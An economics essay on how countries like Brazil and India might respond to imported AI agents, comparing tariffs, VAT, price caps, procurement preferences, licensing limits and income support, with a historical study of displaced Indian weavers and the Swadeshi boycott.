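People who expect imported AI to repeat the harm done to India are the most likely to support a tax on foreign AI alone. Those who blame machines for that harm would expect such a tax to shift work to home-built AI rather than back to people, so a tax meant to slow job losses would have to cover both. Supporters of free trade would generally prefer VAT, which treats home and foreign suppliers alike. Like India's cotton duty and excise of 1896, it raises revenue without protecting anybody. Most businesses can reclaim VAT, so it hardly affects their choice between an AI agent and a bookkeeper.

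### What a tax costs the firms that use AI

A tariff on an input protects its local producers at the expense of its local users. In 1922, India put a 5% duty on imported yarn. The duty helped the spinning mills but made yarn more expensive for handloom weavers, who were competing with mills that spun their own.

Exporters have the most trouble passing on the cost of a tax on foreign AI services. Suppose a software firm sells its work abroad for 100 and spends 30 on foreign AI, which leaves 70 for wages and profits. If the AI supplier passes on a 50% tax in full, the firm's AI bill rises to 45 and it has 55 left, a fall of 21%. The firm can't raise its prices, because its customers can buy from a competitor in a country without the tax, so it may have to dismiss programmers even though the tax was meant to protect bookkeepers' jobs.

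A government could refund the tax to exporters. This would fit Levy Yeyati's finding that foreign AI agents are more likely to benefit a country when exporters use them than when local service firms do. But a firm with customers both at home and abroad would have an incentive to claim that it used most of its AI for foreign customers.

A local accounting firm can pass on more of the tax to its clients. A shopkeeper who could never afford a lawyer would also pay more for AI advice, although her use of it doesn't take work from anyone. Jose reports modelling in which the costs to consumers and businesses would probably outweigh the revenue from digital duties, but notes that other studies, with different assumptions, project much more revenue. Critics also doubt that protected firms could survive in countries without a large domestic or regional market.

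### Capping fees and helping customers switch

A competition authority can reduce the supplier's profit without making AI more expensive for local firms. If it capped the agent's price at 20, the São Paulo firm would pay 10 less and California would receive 10 less. The cap has to cover access and usage fees together, for the reasons Athey and Scott Morton give.

The supplier bears the cost of a cap if it stays in the country, but it can recover some of its profit by offering an older model, answering more slowly or charging separately for support. A regulator would struggle to detect a small drop in quality. The supplier can also leave, and is much more likely to leave Paraguay than Brazil, so small countries would do better to set caps jointly with their neighbours.

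Rules that make it easier to change suppliers are less likely to drive a supplier away. The regulator can require a supplier to hand over a client's records in a standard format so another company's agent can take over the work. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban cloud companies from charging customers for switching. These rules help only if there is a rival worth switching to. A supplier can also comply and still keep its customers, for example by handing over the records without the corrections that taught its agent how each client prefers to record expenses.

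These measures should appeal to supporters of free trade, since buyers gain most from cheap imports when suppliers compete, and people worried about money going abroad can support them too. But cheaper agents replace more bookkeepers, so the measures can make job losses worse. They may also lead to a trade dispute. Covington reports that Trump has raised the possibility of a Section 301 investigation into fines the EU imposed on American technology companies under its digital rules.

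### Buying for the state

Governments buy a lot of office work for tax offices, courts, schools and hospitals. They can favour local AI suppliers, for example by accepting local bids up to 25% more expensive than foreign ones. WTO rules leave them unusually free to do so, because the services agreement largely exempts government purchases and a separate procurement agreement binds only the countries that have joined it. India has not joined, and Brazil withdrew its application in 2023.

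When a government buys from a domestic supplier that charges more than a foreign one, taxpayers cover the difference. Suppose a tax office can buy a foreign AI agent for 80 or a Brazilian one for 100, and the Brazilian company spends 40 of its 100 on foreign models and computing. Choosing the Brazilian agent cuts payments abroad from 80 to 40. If the company's programmers would otherwise have been idle, the country is 40 better off. If they would have earned just as much elsewhere, it is 20 worse off, unless the company learns something from the contract that it can use to win other customers.

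The easiest way around a preference for local suppliers is to sell an American AI agent under a Brazilian name. The contract therefore has to specify how much of the work the supplier must do in Brazil. The more local work it requires, the fewer suppliers can bid, and officials may have to choose between a poor local agent and no agent at all.

Aaronson (2025) finds in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that policies favouring national AI companies mostly seem to help countries that already have large technology firms. Other countries can't match the spending of governments such as Saudi Arabia's, which planned to invest $40 billion in AI companies at home and abroad. Favouring local companies will probably work best for local tasks, such as reading Brazilian court files.

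People who fear the loss of skills and income have a good reason to support favouring Brazilian suppliers when Brazil's government buys AI services. This policy does not help clerks in the tax office, who lose their jobs to a Brazilian AI agent instead of a foreign one. Free traders would usually prefer the cheaper bid, though they might accept a small preference for Brazilian suppliers to keep a second supplier in the market.

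### Local offices and licences

Governments can require AI suppliers to open a local subsidiary or keep customers' data in the country. A subsidiary gives courts and tax inspectors a local company to pursue. But most of its income can go abroad as fees to the parent company for use of the model. A subsidiary that earns 100 and pays its parent 90 for the model has 10 left for local costs and any taxable profit.

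Data rules affect trade even when governments write them to protect privacy. By 2024 the EU had recognised only fifteen countries' privacy laws as good enough for personal data to flow there freely, according to Aaronson. India's 2023 law instead allows transfers to any country the government has not restricted. Neither approach ensures that a local company does the work. A large American cloud company can afford a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a small foreign competitor can, so a strict local storage rule might strengthen the biggest suppliers.

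Licensing can slow job losses more directly. Requiring a licensed accountant to sign a business's accounts protects few bookkeepers, but limiting how many clients each accountant can sign for would have more effect. With a limit of 50, a town with 1,000 businesses would need 20 accountants, however good the software became. Clients would pay higher fees, and some would keep informal accounts or register their business elsewhere.

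A limit on client numbers applies whether the AI agent comes from California or São Paulo. It therefore suits people who think that AI will replace workers wherever it is built and that slowing the change is worthwhile. Free traders would object that it makes accounting as expensive as before. Accountants would probably be its strongest supporters, since they gain from it even if their clients lose. A government that wanted only to give people time to adjust could raise the permitted number of clients each year until the limit no longer restricted anyone.

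### Income support and retraining

Income support compensates people who lose work while leaving firms free to use the cheapest AI. Taxpayers pay for it, including the firms and customers who gained from cheap AI agents. No trade agreement prevents such support, and it gives the United States no obvious reason to retaliate.

Replacing lost wages is hardest to afford when a country needs it most. In Levy Yeyati's scenario for Brazil where AI agents cost half as much as people, national income falls by 12% and paid hours by 23%. Suppose national income was initially 100, including 60 in wages, and the government replaces half the pay for each lost hour. The payments would cost 6.9, or about 8% of the remaining income of 88. Brazil spends about 14 on foreign agents in the same scenario, so a 20% tax on that spending would raise less than 3, under half the cost of the payments.

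A government that supports workers displaced by foreign AI has to decide who qualifies. The United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs because of imports, and the programme stopped accepting new applicants in 2022. Under a similar rule, a bookkeeper in Brazil would find it hard to prove that foreign AI had replaced her if her employer used a Brazilian product built on an American model. There is also little reason to treat her differently from a colleague who lost his job to a wholly Brazilian product. Supporting anyone who loses work, whatever the cause, would avoid these distinctions but cost more.

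In countries with a lot of informal work, some people will claim support for displaced workers while earning money that the tax office can't detect. A grant for everyone would remove the need to hide earnings. But it would also go to people who have lost nothing, so each displaced worker would get less from the same budget.

Retraining can help only if there are jobs to train for. If 100 former bookkeepers qualify as carers and there are 40 vacancies, at least 60 will still be looking for work, and those who are hired may take jobs that other people would have filled. Public spending on care could create some of the missing vacancies, but it would add to the government's costs.

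All three camps have reasons to support help for displaced workers. Those who think the machines caused the losses see it as the obvious answer, since it works whether or not the AI is foreign. Free traders need it so that people who lose from cheap imports can share in the gains. Those who expect the colonial pattern to repeat would call it necessary but not enough, because benefit payments don't preserve a country's skills or reduce what it pays to foreign suppliers.

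### When weavers found other work

*Adjusting to Obsolescence* (Hai, 2024) found that places where displaced Indian artisans had adjusted well were more likely to join a nationalist boycott of British cloth. Many economists expect the opposite, that people who find new jobs will lose interest in protection.

The boycott, known as the Swadeshi movement, began in 1905 after the British divided the province of Bengal. It urged Indians to buy Indian cloth instead of British. Hai measured how much the railways had improved each town's access to the nearest international port between 1855 and 1900, and checked whether the town held an event for the movement. Some towns were always more likely to get a railway early, so he adjusted for this by comparing the actual timing of construction with many rearranged versions.

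Better access to ports helped farmers export their crops. In districts where access had improved by one standard deviation more, a typical difference between districts, farming took up a 6% larger share of the land. These districts also had more people from weaving communities that had lost their trade. Skilled artisans there had higher wages and lower unemployment than those in less connected places. Yet towns whose access had improved by one standard deviation more were about six percentage points more likely to take part in the movement, a 57% increase over the average town.

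Hai rules out greater competition from imports as the reason. He argues that the weavers earned more as farmers but still resented losing a trade that had been part of who they were. Moving to well-connected districts brought them together and put them in contact with educated townspeople who blamed British free trade policy and knew how to organise.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the data show which towns held events but not who attended them. The railways might have encouraged protest in other ways, such as by carrying newspapers and speakers. People also resented British rule for reasons unrelated to cloth, whereas American AI companies do not govern India or Brazil.

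Modern studies that Hai cites report mixed results on Trade Adjustment Assistance. In one, American counties that faced import competition were less likely to ask for protection if they had traditionally relied on the programme. In another, the programme made workers more likely to mobilise against incumbent politicians, because they learned from it that they had lost their jobs to trade.

A government that finds new work for displaced bookkeepers may still face demands to keep foreign AI out. Those demands could come sooner than they did in India. In Hai's account, the weavers there needed educated townspeople to help them organise, but many displaced office workers will be educated townspeople themselves and may not need that help.
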